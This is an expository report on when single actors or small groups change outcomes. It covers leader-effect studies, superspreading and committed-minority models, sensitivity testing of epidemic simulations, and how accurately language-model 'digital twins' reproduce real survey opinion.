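Voters who dismiss leaders after bad years could create a pattern that looks like an effect of leaders, even if leaders made no difference. Berry and Fowler simulated this using the actual link between growth and dismissal. Their test wrongly detected an effect in 5.5 percent of cases instead of the intended 5, which is close enough to ignore.

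They also applied the test to US governors and found no detectable effect on state income or employment, although governors did affect state revenue, federal aid and property crime. Whether someone is an outlier actor therefore depends on the outcome. The governor of New York could stop a toll with one order, but an adviser would have little reason to expect a new governor to change the state's growth rate.

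### Which leaders made the difference

Easterly and Pennings accept that leaders matter for growth and try to find out which ones do. They borrow a method that economists use to estimate how much each teacher adds to pupils' test scores. Their model removes regional trends from a country's annual growth and treats the rest as the sum of a leader effect, a lasting country effect and random noise. In their simulations, the noise has a standard deviation of 5 points, compared with 1.5 for the leader effect and 1 for the country effect.

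The best estimate of a leader's effect is therefore only a fraction of the growth under that leader. Leaving out the country effect for simplicity, the fraction for a leader who serves T years is

(leader variance) / (leader variance + noise variance/T)

For six years in office this is 2.25/(2.25 + 25/6), or 0.35. If growth was 3 points above normal in those years, the best estimate is that the leader contributed about 1 point. The 95 percent interval runs from −1.3 to 3.4, so the leader may well have lowered growth. Growth would have to be almost 7 points above normal for six years for the interval to exclude zero.

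Easterly and Pennings applied the full method to 646 leaders who served at least three years. For 602 of them, or 93 percent, they could not distinguish the leader's contribution from zero. Seretse Khama of Botswana ranks first among the other 44, at 3.25 points a year. Deng Xiaoping, who usually gets the credit for China's boom, is not among the 44, because China's growth is very noisy and was also high under most of its other leaders. The Brazilian president Emílio Médici is included, although historians often credit his finance minister for the growth of those years.

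This is compatible with Jones and Olken's result. Across their 57 deaths, growth changed by about 4.3 points in a typical case, compared with the 3.8 that chance would produce. That excess is informative as an average over 57 cases, but a change of 4 points in a single country is unremarkable whether or not the leader mattered. Similarly, a doctor can know from a large trial that a drug helps some patients without knowing whether it cured a particular patient.

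Judging leaders by growth during their time in office is less accurate than assuming that every leader is average. In Easterly and Pennings's simulations, the first method has a typical error of 3.2 percentage points and the second 1.5. Their own method, the best available for this kind of model, only reduces the error to 1.3. An adviser should be wary of any forecast that depends on a particular leader's economic record. This includes forecasts from a language model, which has presumably learned leaders' reputations from the same books and newspapers that people read.

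The three studies' findings differ more for democracies. The table shows each study's estimate of how much a leader one standard deviation better than average adds to yearly growth.

| Study | Method | Autocracies | Democracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Olken | Deaths in office | 2.1 points | None detected |
| Berry and Fowler | Shuffled terms of office | About 2 points | None detected |
| Easterly and Pennings | Growth within and between terms | 1.35 points | 1.04 points |

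The studies may disagree partly because they classify countries differently. Jones and Olken use a country's political system in the year before the leader's death, Berry and Fowler separate out countries that switched between systems, and Easterly and Pennings count those countries as autocracies. Their estimates for the two systems are also too uncertain to show a real difference. Democratic leaders make up 36 percent of the 44 exceptions Easterly and Pennings find but 27 percent of the sample, because growth is steadier in democracies, which makes a leader's contribution easier to see. Institutional constraints probably limit how much a leader can affect an economy, but the evidence does not justify treating elected leaders as harmless.

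### Coaches and chief executives

Outside politics, sports teams offer some of the clearest evidence. Berry and Fowler, in *How Much Do Coaches Matter*, use the same shuffling test and detect an effect of coaches in American football, basketball, baseball and ice hockey. Coaches generally account for 20 to 30 percent of the variation in a team's success, about the same as national leaders' share of the variation in growth.

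Teams dismiss coaches for losing, so cause is harder to establish than in politics. In the National Football League, a season one standard deviation better lowers the chance of a new coach by 13 percentage points, from a base of 24 percent. Even so, the false alarm rate in simulations stayed below 9 percent for every sport, so dismissals are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

Berry and Fowler found little evidence that chief executives affect their firms' performance. The test often misses effects that account for only about 5 percent of the variation, so a small effect may exist. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that when a large firm is an outlier actor, its chief executive is one too. Nokia contributed a large part of Finland's growth in 2000, but that does not mean a different chief executive would have changed that growth.

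### When easily influenced people matter more

The strongest case against looking for powerful individuals comes from research on how opinions and products spread. Marketers have long believed that a small group of "influentials" determines what everyone else adopts. *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation* (Watts and Dodds, 2007) tested this idea in simulations of 10,000 people, each of whom could influence a few others.

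In Watts and Dodds's simulation, each person adopts a new idea once a large enough share of their contacts has done so. In the main example, this threshold is 18 percent on average. Someone with that threshold and five contacts adopts as soon as one of them does, since one in five is 20 percent. Someone with six contacts needs two. The simulation starts with a single adopter and runs until nobody else adopts. Watts and Dodds compare the cascades, or chains of adoption, started by an average person to those started by an "influential", meaning anyone in the top 10 percent for number of people influenced.

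The structure of the network matters much more than who starts a cascade. An idea dies out if people have too few contacts, because it cannot travel far, or too many, because hardly anyone will adopt it on the example of one contact. Between these extremes, large cascades are possible and almost anyone can start one. When the average person influences three others, an influential person reaches about six, but starts cascades that are barely larger than the average person's. The early adopters who spread the idea are mostly easy to influence. In Science News' *The Power of Being Influenced*, Dodds compares the process to a forest fire, since a match starts a large fire only where the wood is dry.

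Real influence may be far more unequal than this, so Watts and Dodds also built a network in which the most influential person reaches 119 others instead of 12. Influentials now mattered more, and where cascades were only just possible, the cascades they started were over ten times as large as average. Yet cascades in this network were smaller on average than in the more equal one, because a few people had so many of the connections that easily influenced people had fewer through which to pass the idea on. When Watts and Dodds instead arranged people in close-knit groups, influentials sometimes started smaller cascades than average people did.

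These are simulations, and Watts and Dodds describe their models as neither realistic nor exhaustive. Little was known at the time about who influences whom, so they had to assume the shape of the network.

Much of the apparent conflict with Jones and Olken arises because the two studies cover different people. Watts and Dodds count only informal influence between people who deal with one another directly. They leave out heads of government, chief executives and media figures, the people most likely to be outlier actors in policy. Machel, for example, did not need to persuade his acquaintances one by one to nationalise Mozambique's land.

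The real disagreement is about people who can succeed only if many others choose to follow them, such as a protest leader or a campaigner against a vaccine. One view is that the outcome depends on that person, and the other is that the public was ready and someone else would have started the movement. The assassination study comes closest to testing this, because a move to democracy usually needs many people to act. It found that an autocrat's death changed the odds of such a move, but the autocrat was an obstacle to change rather than someone starting a movement.

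The 2,107 supersharers of false news are also hard to classify. They have no formal authority, but many have audiences closer in size to a newspaper columnist's than to an ordinary person's. They shared 80 percent of the false news, but that figure measures their activity and doesn't show what would happen without them. To find out, a researcher would need a chance event comparable to an unplanned death, such as a technical fault that stopped a random subset of them from sharing.

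### What to ask about a particular case

An adviser can rarely run any of these tests on the person in question, and one person's past record is too noisy to be conclusive. Asking about the person's situation is usually more practical.

**How constrained is the actor?** The adviser should find out who could overrule the decision and how quickly. Rank is a poor guide, since Governor Hochul halted the New York toll immediately, while a president who tried to end it lost in court. The answer also depends on the outcome being studied, because the same governor has much less control over the state's economy.

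**Can the actor be replaced?** If any likely successor would do the same, the individual's character matters little, but the risk remains. The owner of the 4,000 delivery vans can double the town's traffic, and so could anyone who bought the firm. Another governor might also have given in to the same worries about New York's economic recovery. If so, the adviser should study the pressures on the office rather than the officeholder's biography.

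**How receptive is the population?** This matters when the actor needs willing followers, which Governor Hochul did not. If the actor is campaigning against a vaccine, the adviser should ask how many people would refuse it after hearing from one source and how many only after hearing from several. If most need several, even a very prominent campaigner may fail. If many need only one, silencing the campaigner will probably achieve little, because almost anyone else could start the same cascade.

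## Testing agent-based models for the effect of small groups

An adviser who suspects that one actor could outweigh the rest can add that actor to a simulation and see what changes. Agent-based models suit this test because they represent each person separately, so one agent can differ from all the others. But an adviser usually receives a model that somebody else built for another purpose and checked against averages.

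### How modellers build and check a model

A modeller writes the agents' rules and sets the parameters, which are the numbers the rules depend on. Some parameters come from measurements, such as household sizes from a census. Nobody has measured the others, so the modeller calibrates them by adjusting them until the model's output matches known data, such as last month's hospital admissions. The modeller then validates the model by comparing its output with data not used in the calibration.

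In *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) complain that published "predictions" often only reproduce patterns that were already known. Adding detail to make a model more realistic can make this problem worse, because it gives modellers more parameters to adjust until the output fits them.

Even a model that passes validation may have the wrong rules. Suppose people with a disease are infectious for five days, meet 15 people a day and infect 2 percent of them. Each case causes 15 × 0.02 × 5 = 1.5 new infections on average. If they meet only five people a day but infect 6 percent of them, the average is also 1.5, so both versions of the model fit the same case counts. A rule that limits everyone to ten contacts a day cuts the average to 1.0 in the first version and has no effect in the second. Modellers use the term equifinality for cases like this,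 where different rules or parameters fit the same data but can produce different predictions once the policy changes.

Outliers make equifinality harder to detect. If a powerful actor did nothing unusual during the period the data cover, a model without that actor fits as well as a model that includes it. Sampling can also remove the actor. The MATSim simulation of the New York toll ran 4 percent of its synthetic residents, and a random sample of that size has a 96 percent chance of leaving out any particular person.

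### How sensitive CovidSim is to its inputs

CovidSim, an epidemic model from Imperial College London, helped turn the British government towards suppressing COVID-19 in March 2020. It places simulated people in areas with realistic population densities, where they can infect one another at home, school, university and work. Many of its 940 input parameters, such as those for vaccination, had no role in the COVID-19 runs.

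Computational scientists later tested how much the uncertainty in these inputs affected the predicted deaths. With advice from the Imperial team, they examined 60 parameters, kept the 19 that mattered most, and gave each a range of plausible values. They then ran the model about 3,000 times for each of two scenarios.

In the stricter scenario, the original report predicted 8,700 deaths. The new runs averaged almost double that, and a few produced five or six times the original figure. The standard deviation was about 20 percent of the mean for the inputs and 61 percent for predicted deaths, so the model tripled the relative uncertainty. In the looser scenario, the model doubled it.

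Three parameters accounted for about half of the variance in deaths in the stricter scenario and two-thirds in the looser one: the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the effect of social distancing on contacts, and the delay before infected people isolated. The last two depend on how officials and the public respond, which cannot be measured in a laboratory.

Varying the inputs did not make the model's predictions match what happened. Britain's actual death count was well above the range predicted in the stricter scenario, and the looser scenario's predictions were only somewhat closer. The simulated epidemic started too slowly, probably because the real one had begun earlier. The Imperial team had not claimed to predict the death count, however. Its main conclusions were that doing nothing would be disastrous and that the country would need several measures at once,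 and neither depends on whether the death count was 8,700 or twice that.

CovidSim also shows how a model can include a powerful actor without representing that actor's choices. In the stricter scenario, schools close and social distancing begins whenever more than 60 new patients enter intensive care in a week, and both measures end when the number falls below 15. The government in the model always follows this rule, and varying the 19 parameters never changes it. None of the 3,000 runs therefore includes a prime minister who hesitates for two weeks or lifts the measures early under pressure from colleagues.

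Modellers can test a model's rules only by replacing them. *Simulate, Reason, Decide* (2026) reports such a test of another COVID-19 simulation. When people mixed through a social network instead of uniformly, the peak rose by 14.9 percent and deaths by 8,855. Immunity that faded after 180 days raised the peak by 22.3 percent and deaths by 15,240. A modeller who varied only the infection and recovery rates would have missed both effects.

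### Two epidemics with the same average

Models can ignore differences between people by assuming uniform mixing, or by giving every infected person the same capacity to infect others. Suppose that in two epidemics each case causes an average of 1.5 new infections (R = 1.5). In the first, chance alone determines how many people each case infects, so the number follows a Poisson distribution. In the second, people also differ in how infectious they are or how many others they meet, and the number follows a negative binomial distribution, whose dispersion parameter, k, is lower when infections are more concentrated. At k = 0.1, 76 percent of cases in the second epidemic infect nobody, compared with 22 percent in the first.

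Let q be the probability that an outbreak starting from one case dies out. If that case infects n people, the outbreak dies out only if all n of the chains they start die out, which has probability qⁿ. Averaging over n gives

q = P(0) + P(1)q + P(2)q² + …

where P(n) is the probability of infecting exactly n people. For the two distributions this becomes

Poisson: q = e^(−R(1−q))

Negative binomial: q = (1 + R(1−q)/k)^(−k)

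The value q = 1 always solves both equations, but when R is above 1, the smaller solution is the correct one. For R = 1.5, this solution is 0.42 in the Poisson epidemic and 0.93 in the negative binomial epidemic with k = 0.1.

This difference doesn't show up in the average, so a model that fits the average curve could describe either epidemic. In both, one initial case leads to an average of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, new cases in the tenth generation of infections. That average includes the outbreaks that have died out, and among those still going, the tenth generation has about 99 new cases in the Poisson epidemic and about 830 in the other.

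The evidence for unequal spreading is strong, although the value of k is uncertain. *Superspreading and heterogeneity in transmission of SARS, MERS, and COVID-19* puts k between 0.12 and 0.20 for the 2003 SARS outbreak. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* puts it at about 0.1 for COVID-19, based on the fact that some countries had imported cases but little local spread. If each imported case has a 93 percent chance of not starting an epidemic, a country that imports ten cases has about even odds of avoiding one. A k of 0.1 means that roughly 10 percent of cases caused 80 percent of the spread.

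Later estimates were mostly higher. Wegehaupt, Endo and Vassall (2023), in *Superspreading, overdispersion and their implications in the SARS-CoV-2 (COVID-19) pandemic*, reviewed 28 studies, and in 26 of them the estimate of k was below 1. The estimates ranged from 0.04 to 2.97, with a median of 0.31, and the pooled estimate was 0.41 (95 percent interval 0.23 to 0.60). Some of this variation is real, since k differs between settings. In Hunan, China, it was 0.72 among household contacts but 0.14 among contacts in the wider community.

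An adviser needs to know whether such differences affect the choice of policy. Suppose a government can either cut everyone's contacts by a quarter or ban large gatherings, which would prevent anyone from infecting more than eight people. The table gives R under each policy, from a starting value of 1.5.

| Spread of infections | Chance that one case's outbreak dies out, with no policy | R after the contact cut | R after the gathering ban |
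|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 42% | 1.13 | 1.50 |
| k = 0.41 (pooled COVID-19 estimate) | 79% | 1.13 | 1.38 |
| k = 0.16 (middle of the SARS range) | 90% | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| k = 0.10 (early COVID-19 estimate) | 93% | 1.13 | 0.96 |

At k = 0.1, the ban alone would end the epidemic because it brings R below 1. At the pooled estimate of k, it has much less effect than the contact cut. Wegehaupt and colleagues write that measures aimed at high-risk groups are likely to work better than population-wide ones when superspreading is strong. In this example, the level of superspreading at which the ban starts to work better than the contact cut is within the range of published estimates.

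Even an accurate k measures only how unequal spreading is, not why. *The counterintuitive implications of superspreading diseases* distinguishes very sociable people from people whose bodies shed more virus. Sociable people tend to catch the disease early as well as spread it, so an outbreak may slow down once most of them have been infected. People who shed more virus are not necessarily more likely to catch it, so they can keep driving the outbreak. Two models could therefore start with the same k but later predict different outbreaks.

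### How a committed minority changes a convention

Small groups can also matter by being persistent. Modellers study this with committed minorities, whose members keep promoting one option and never change their minds.

*Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) models a population in which everyone starts with opinion B, except for a committed few who hold A. At each step, a randomly chosen speaker voices an opinion they hold to a random listener. A listener who does not hold that opinion adds it to their own. If the listener already holds it, both speaker and listener drop any other opinion. An ordinary B-holder who hears A therefore becomes undecided, and an undecided listener keeps only the opinion they hear. Committed agents speak under the same rules but always keep A.

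When the committed group is small, most people hear B again before they hear A a second time, so B survives. When the group is just under 9.8 percent of the population, about 65 percent of people still hold only B. Once it passes that threshold, everyone ends up with A, and the time this takes grows with the logarithm of the population size, so even a large society switches quickly. Below the threshold, the time grows exponentially with population size, so a large society in practice never switches.

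The exact threshold depends on details that seem minor. Mistry, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus*, changed one rule so that only the listener updates. If p is the committed share of the population, the share that holds only B can settle at a value above zero only if

p² − 14p + 1 ≥ 0

which for a minority means p ≤ 7 − 4√3, or 7.2 percent. The change leaves another property of the model alone, namely how the time to reach agreement grows with population size when nobody is committed. Data on how quickly groups of different sizes agree would therefore not show which rule is right, or whether the threshold is 7 or 10 percent.

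Mistry and colleagues also let people differ in how often they speak, using a heavy-tailed distribution with a tail index of 1.5. If the committed people were chosen at random, the threshold stayed at 7.2 percent. If they were the most active speakers, it fell to about 0.1 percent in the equations and 0.2 percent (20 people) in simulations of 10,000 people. Under this distribution, the most active 0.1 percent do about 7 percent of the talking, so the two thresholds agree when measured in messages instead of people. A group's share of the conversation may therefore be more informative to an adviser than its share of the population.

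Division between communities made change harder. On a real network of 1,222 American political blogs, split between liberals and conservatives, change required the most active blogs to make up 5 percent of the total. When the researchers removed the division by rewiring the links at random, 0.9 percent was enough.

### The experiments

Centola, Becker and colleagues tested the idea on people in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018). They recruited 194 participants online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, randomly paired participants saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. Both gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents otherwise. Participants saw only their partner's answer and did not know how large their group was. Every group soon settled on one name.

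Confederates of the researchers then began typing a different name and continued until the end. In the five groups where they made up less than 25 percent, an average of only 6 percent of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with 25 to 31 percent, most participants switched. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference. The largest minority that failed was 21 percent and the smallest that succeeded was 25 percent, so the ten groups showed a threshold but did not locate it exactly.

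Centola and colleagues had predicted a threshold of about 24 percent from a model that differs from Xie and colleagues' in one respect. Ordinary agents use the name they have heard most often in their last 12 interactions as listeners, rather than voicing a random opinion from their list, so a few encounters with a new name are not enough to convert them. This rule correctly predicted about 80 percent of participants' choices. Centola and colleagues also found that the threshold rises to 40 percent if agents remember 100 interactions, and falls below 10 percent if they like the new option twice as much as the old one.

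In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran a similar game with language models from 2023 and 2024 in place of people. Groups of 24 or 48 agents settled on one of two letters, and committed agents then promoted the other. The share of committed agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2 percent with Llama-3-70B (one agent in a group of 48) to 67 percent with Llama-2-70b.

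Part of this range comes from the letters themselves. Individual agents showed no clear preference at the start, but the groups came to favour one letter as they played. A minority that promoted the favoured letter succeeded more easily, and groups of Llama-3.1-70B agents abandoned the other letter even when no agents were committed to the favoured one. An adviser who simulates a campaign with language models could therefore mistake a bias of the model for public opinion, and would not find that bias by testing agents one at a time. Such agents also tend to vary too little.

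### Why the thresholds do not carry over to politics

Centola and colleagues do not expect 25 percent to be a universal value, and they reject reading these results as evidence that winning over a quarter of voters is enough to change a country. Ashery and colleagues cite estimates from outside the laboratory that range from 0.3 to 40 percent.

The participants were paid to agree and had no reason to care which name won. In a dispute about abortion or taxes, people lose something if the other side wins, and many would rather disagree than give in. The models also have only one committed group, while most political causes face opponents who are just as stubborn. In the models, activists never tire and pairs meet at random. The result for political blogs suggests that assuming random meetings understates how many activists are needed in a divided society.

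A small group's influence can depend as much on timing as on size. In the simulations in *Role of Committed Minorities in Times of Crisis* (2012), a committed minority had negligible influence while people were strongly attached to a consensus, but could impose its view when the consensus was already unstable. A model that uses the same size threshold for all conditions would not capture this difference.

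Some political decisions, such as Governor Hochul's order, need no shift in opinion. An adviser can use a committed-minority model to explore what would make a small group more effective, such as greater activity or fewer divisions between communities. To apply the model's percentage to an electorate, the adviser would have to measure how often people interact, what they prefer and who opposes the change, and including those measurements would probably change the percentage.

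### What agent-based models do well

The same experiments also show an advantage of agent-based models over models that contain only averages, which is a reason not to reject them as too fragile to use. Mistry and colleagues could give each agent a different level of activity and then choose which agents were committed. The threshold fell from 7 percent when the committed agents were chosen at random to 0.1 percent when they were chosen for being talkative. Average activity was the same in both cases, so a model with only that average could not have shown the difference.

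Agent-based models are also good for exploring mechanisms. Wu and colleagues point to Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, in which simple rules about neighbours produce segregated communities. The model is useful because it shows that this process is possible, even though it does not copy any particular city. Similarly, the branching model of an epidemic cannot predict whether the next outbreak will survive, but it shows why nine outbreaks might fade before the tenth overwhelms the hospitals.

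These strengths suggest using a model to find out what could overturn a recommendation, instead of asking it for a single forecast.

### Inserting an extreme agent

The test compares policies twice, with and without an extreme agent.

1. Run every policy over the plausible range of each uncertain parameter, and record how the policies rank. Researchers who advised Cornell University on reopening in 2020 ran in-person teaching under 2,000 combinations of parameters, as *Modeling for COVID-19 college reopening decisions* describes.
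2. Add one agent with far more reach than anyone else. The largest past case gives a starting value, but it is probably too low, since records usually miss the largest cases.
3. Raise the agent's reach in steps, from ordinary to the most extreme value that seems credible.
4. Repeat this with the agent acting early, late and at moments when the system is already unstable.
5. Report the smallest reach that changes the ranking, and the timing at which it does so.

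One example is the epidemic with R = 1.5, where infections follow the Poisson distribution. The government again chooses between cutting all contacts by a quarter and banning large gatherings, and it wants the fewest cases over ten generations. The extreme agent is one extra infected person, who would infect 40 or 100 others if there were no policy. The contact cut reduces those 100 infections to 75, while the ban reduces them to eight. The table shows the average total number of cases, leaving out the extra person.

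| Extra person's reach | When that person is infected | Cases with contact cut | Cases with gathering ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra person | – | 21 | 171 |
| 40 | At the start | 561 | 1,078 |
| 100 | At the start | 1,370 | 1,078 |
| 100 | Fifth generation | 502 | 276 |
| 100 | Eighth generation | 181 | 191 |

Without the extra person, the contact cut is much better. If that person infects 100 others, the ban is better when the person is infected at the start or in the fifth generation, but not in the eighth, when too little time remains for the extra infections to multiply. The ranking changes most easily when the person is infected in the fourth generation, where about 51 extra infections are enough. The adviser can report that the contact cut is the better policy unless one person could infect more than about 50 others, and then ask epidemiologists how likely that is. The simulation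 can't be used to estimate this likelihood, because the adviser invented the extra person. If the ranking does change, the adviser still has to choose between the policies.

Some actors need a different kind of agent because they change the policy itself. For the New York toll, the extreme agent would be a governor who can cancel it. If the governor cancels it, traffic is the same whether the toll was set at $15 or $9. The ranking of the two prices then depends on which is more likely to stay in force, which a traffic model can't estimate.

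## Testing populations simulated by language models

In a rule-based simulation, the modeller has to write down how people behave. A language model can replace those rules because its training text includes much of what people have written about tolls, vaccines and taxes. An adviser can describe a New Yorker in a prompt, ask for that person's view of a $9 toll, and do the same for thousands of others. The result resembles a survey but may contain much less disagreement than a real one.

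### How researchers make simulated respondents

The easiest method is a demographic prompt, which lists facts such as a person's age, education, income and party and tells the model to answer as that person would. Such a prompt describes a type of person rather than a specific individual.

A digital twin is a simulated copy of one real person and needs detailed information about that person. J. S. Park and colleagues had an AI interviewer question 1,052 Americans for two hours each and put the transcripts, about 6,500 words per person, into the prompts (described in Kinzinger and Hartmann, *Synthetic Personalities*, 2026). Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, instead filled each prompt with one person's answers to more than 500 survey questions about personality, reasoning, money and other subjects, which had taken that person nearly two and a half hours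 to complete.

Companies rarely have data collected for building twins, so Kinzinger and Hartmann built their own from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a general survey that has followed households since 1984.

Fine-tuning changes the model rather than the prompt, by training an existing model further on records of what real people chose. One such model, Centaur, was fine-tuned on ten million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments.

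### Why the answers drift towards an average persona

Suppose a model correctly assigns each Democrat in a city a 60 percent chance of supporting a toll and each Republican a 40 percent chance. If it always gives the most likely answer, every simulated Democrat supports the toll and every simulated Republican opposes it. The gap between the parties grows from 20 points to 100, and the disagreement within each party disappears.

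Most software avoids this by drawing answers at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely answer. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1, 60 percent of the simulated Democrats support the toll. At T = 0.7, the setting Peng and colleagues used, 64 percent do, and the figure approaches 100 percent as T approaches 0.

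Temperature causes little distortion at ordinary settings, so the model's own probabilities are probably already too concentrated. One likely cause is the training that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant. Kinzinger and Hartmann cite Binz and colleagues (2026), who found that this training makes models from several families behave less like people. Giving a chat model a persona did not improve its predictions about individuals. Wu and colleagues examined 21 simulation studies and call the result an "average persona" because the simulated people vary less than real ones.

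Even an unbiased model would produce too little variety if it gave its best guess for each person. The best guess is the average answer among everyone who fits the same description, so it leaves out whatever the description does not explain. Let Y be a person's real answer and G the best guess. The remainder, Y − G, is uncorrelated with G, so the covariance of Y and G equals the variance of G. The correlation between guesses and real answers is then

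r = var(G) / (σ_Y × σ_G) = σ_G / σ_Y

which means that the spread of the guesses is r times the real spread. If the guesses correlate 0.5 with the truth, they show half the real variety. Adding random variation would restore the rest, but it would make the guess for each person worse.

### Mean, spread and individuals

An adviser who has real people's answers to some of the questions put to a simulation can test it in three ways. The first is to compare the mean of the simulated answers with the mean of the real ones. Because questions have different scales, researchers divide the difference by the standard deviation of the real answers.

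The second test uses the dispersion ratio, which is the standard deviation of the simulated answers divided by that of the real ones. A ratio below 1 means the simulated answers are too uniform.

The third test applies only to digital twins. For each question, the adviser calculates the correlation between the twins' answers and those of the people they copy. A high correlation means that people who score higher than others tend to have twins that also score higher.

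A simulated population can pass one test and still fail others. If every simulated resident gives the true average answer, the mean is right but the dispersion ratio is 0. If the adviser assigns the real answers to the twins at random, the mean and spread are right but the correlation is about 0.

Researchers also report accuracy, which is one minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale's length. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and their twin answers 6, the twin is off by a sixth of the scale and scores 0.83. High scores are easy to get. If real answers were spread evenly along the scale, answering every question with the midpoint would score 0.75.

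### Nineteen studies of digital twins

Peng and colleagues ran 19 new studies, on subjects from privacy to luxury goods, and asked people and their twins the same questions. They registered all 164 outcomes in advance, so they could not later select those that made the twins look good or bad. To find out how much the personal information contributed, they also ran the same model, GPT-4.1, with only demographic facts and with no description.

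| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation with real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model with no description | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full digital twin | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Adding the 500 answers to the 14 demographic facts made the twins almost no more accurate. The answers did help the twins rank people, but a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation between people.

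The twins' answers also varied too little, with a smaller standard deviation than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answer was 25 percent of the scale away from its own person's answer, but only 18 percent away from the answer the model gave with no description. Despite the personal detail in the twins' descriptions, their answers were closest, at 13 percent, to those the model gave from demographic facts alone.

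The twins' mean differed from the real mean by 0.35 standard deviations on average. Peng and colleagues point out that a sample of about ten real people would have a similar error. The standard error, σ/√n, is 0.32 standard deviations for ten people. Ten interviews cost little, which weakens the argument that simulation saves money, at least for a population that is easy to reach.

Some of the errors were consistently in one direction. The twins trusted other people more than their human counterparts did, accepted hiring by algorithm more readily, and were more willing to pay taxes for healthcare. But Yan and colleagues' simulated voters in Chicago and Houston seemed, if anything, too averse to taxes, so an adviser can't correct both simulations with one standard adjustment. The twins also tended to get factual questions right where people got them wrong, so a government that tested a complicated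 benefit on them might overestimate how many people would understand the application form.

The twins showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stay with a preselected option, in a classic experiment but not in a new experiment on the same effect. The classic result was probably in the model's training text. An adviser should therefore test a simulation on questions whose real answers nobody has published.

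### Better results from a German survey

Kinzinger and Hartmann's twins did much better at telling people apart. The researchers made twins of 500 participants in the German panel, held back 183 questions as a test, and compared 60 combinations of model, prompt format, reasoning mode and amount of information. All three models are small enough to run on a single graphics processor. The highest accuracy was 78.8 percent, and the highest correlation was 0.590, three times the figure in Peng and colleagues' study.

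More information helped. In the combination with the highest correlation, which used the model Qwen 3, demographic facts alone gave a correlation of 0.299. Adding all 728 other available survey questions roughly doubled it, while accuracy rose only from 0.717 to 0.767.

The test questions probably explain much of the difference between the two studies. Kinzinger and Hartmann randomly divided a single survey, using some answers to build the twins and others to test them. About two-thirds of the test questions concerned migration, housing, work or income, and fewer than 4 percent concerned attitudes, values or personality. People's answers to some questions about their jobs and homes reveal a good deal about their answers to others. Peng and colleagues asked about situations that were new to the participants, which is closer to the problem an adviser faces when a policy does not exist yet.

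### Wider gaps between groups, less disagreement within them

In September 2026, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published a comparison of digital twins with its own polls. Smith (2026) reports in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that the twins estimated public opinion poorly and made especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The twins also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal, according to Smith (2026) in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*. Pew has also concluded from the wider research that AI estimates stereotype groups and understate how much people disagree.

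A simulation can exaggerate differences between groups and still understate overall disagreement. The total variance is the sum of the variance within groups and the variance between the groups' means, and errors in the two can partly cancel.

Suppose two parties of equal size rate a policy from 0 to 100. The real averages are 40 and 60, and the ratings within each party have a standard deviation of 25. Each average lies 10 points from the overall mean, so the total variance is 25² + 10² = 725 and the total standard deviation is 26.9. Suppose a simulation gives averages of 30 and 70, with a standard deviation of only 8 within each party. Its total variance is 8² + 20² = 464, and its total standard deviation is 21.5.

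The dispersion ratio within each party is only 8/25, or 0.32, and the gap between the parties has doubled, even though the overall ratio of 21.5/26.9, or 0.80, looks tolerable. If the ratings are normally distributed, about 34 percent of the less favourable party actually rate the policy above 50, compared with 0.6 percent in the simulation. An adviser who looked only at the overall ratio would miss the third of that party that might accept a compromise, so it is worth calculating the ratio within each group as well.

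Adding demographic detail can make estimates worse. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's overall average. The models exaggerated differences between groups on some topics and compressed them on others, and they rarely matched the surveys on which groups differed most. On certain questions they exaggerated differences by education, sex and race while erasing real differences in access to services. These errors are hard to correct because an adviser would have to know their direction for each topic, and sometimes for each model.

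The simulations are less accurate for some groups than for others. Ratto found lower accuracy for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Peng and colleagues' twins were likewise more accurate for richer and better-educated people. They were also more accurate for political moderates than for people with extreme views, whom an adviser looking for potential outlier actors might especially want to study.

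### What a narrow spread does to the extremes

A dispersion ratio somewhat below 1 hardly changes the number of people near the mean, but it can remove nearly everyone far from it. Suppose the strength of opposition to a policy is normally distributed, so that about 1 person in 740 lies more than three standard deviations above the mean. If the simulated standard deviation is only 0.6 of the real one, that point is 3/0.6 = 5 simulated standard deviations above the mean, and only about 1 simulated person in 3.5 million lies beyond it.

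| Dispersion ratio | Share beyond three real standard deviations | Number in a city of 8 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 in 740 | 10,800 |
| 0.9 | 1 in 2,300 | 3,400 |
| 0.8 | 1 in 11,300 | 710 |
| 0.6 | 1 in 3.5 million | 2 |

The ratio of 0.6 is an assumption. It is close to what the best-guess formula gives for the highest correlation in the German study, 0.590, but actual twins need not follow that formula. An adviser should replace it with a ratio measured on questions similar to their own.

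The size of the loss also depends on the assumption that the values follow a normal curve. If the real values have a power-law tail with an index of 1.4, shrinking each to 0.6 of its size reduces the number of people beyond a distant threshold to 0.6^1.4, or 49 percent, of the original number. This loss is much smaller, but the calculation assumes that the simulation keeps the heavy tail and only shrinks it.

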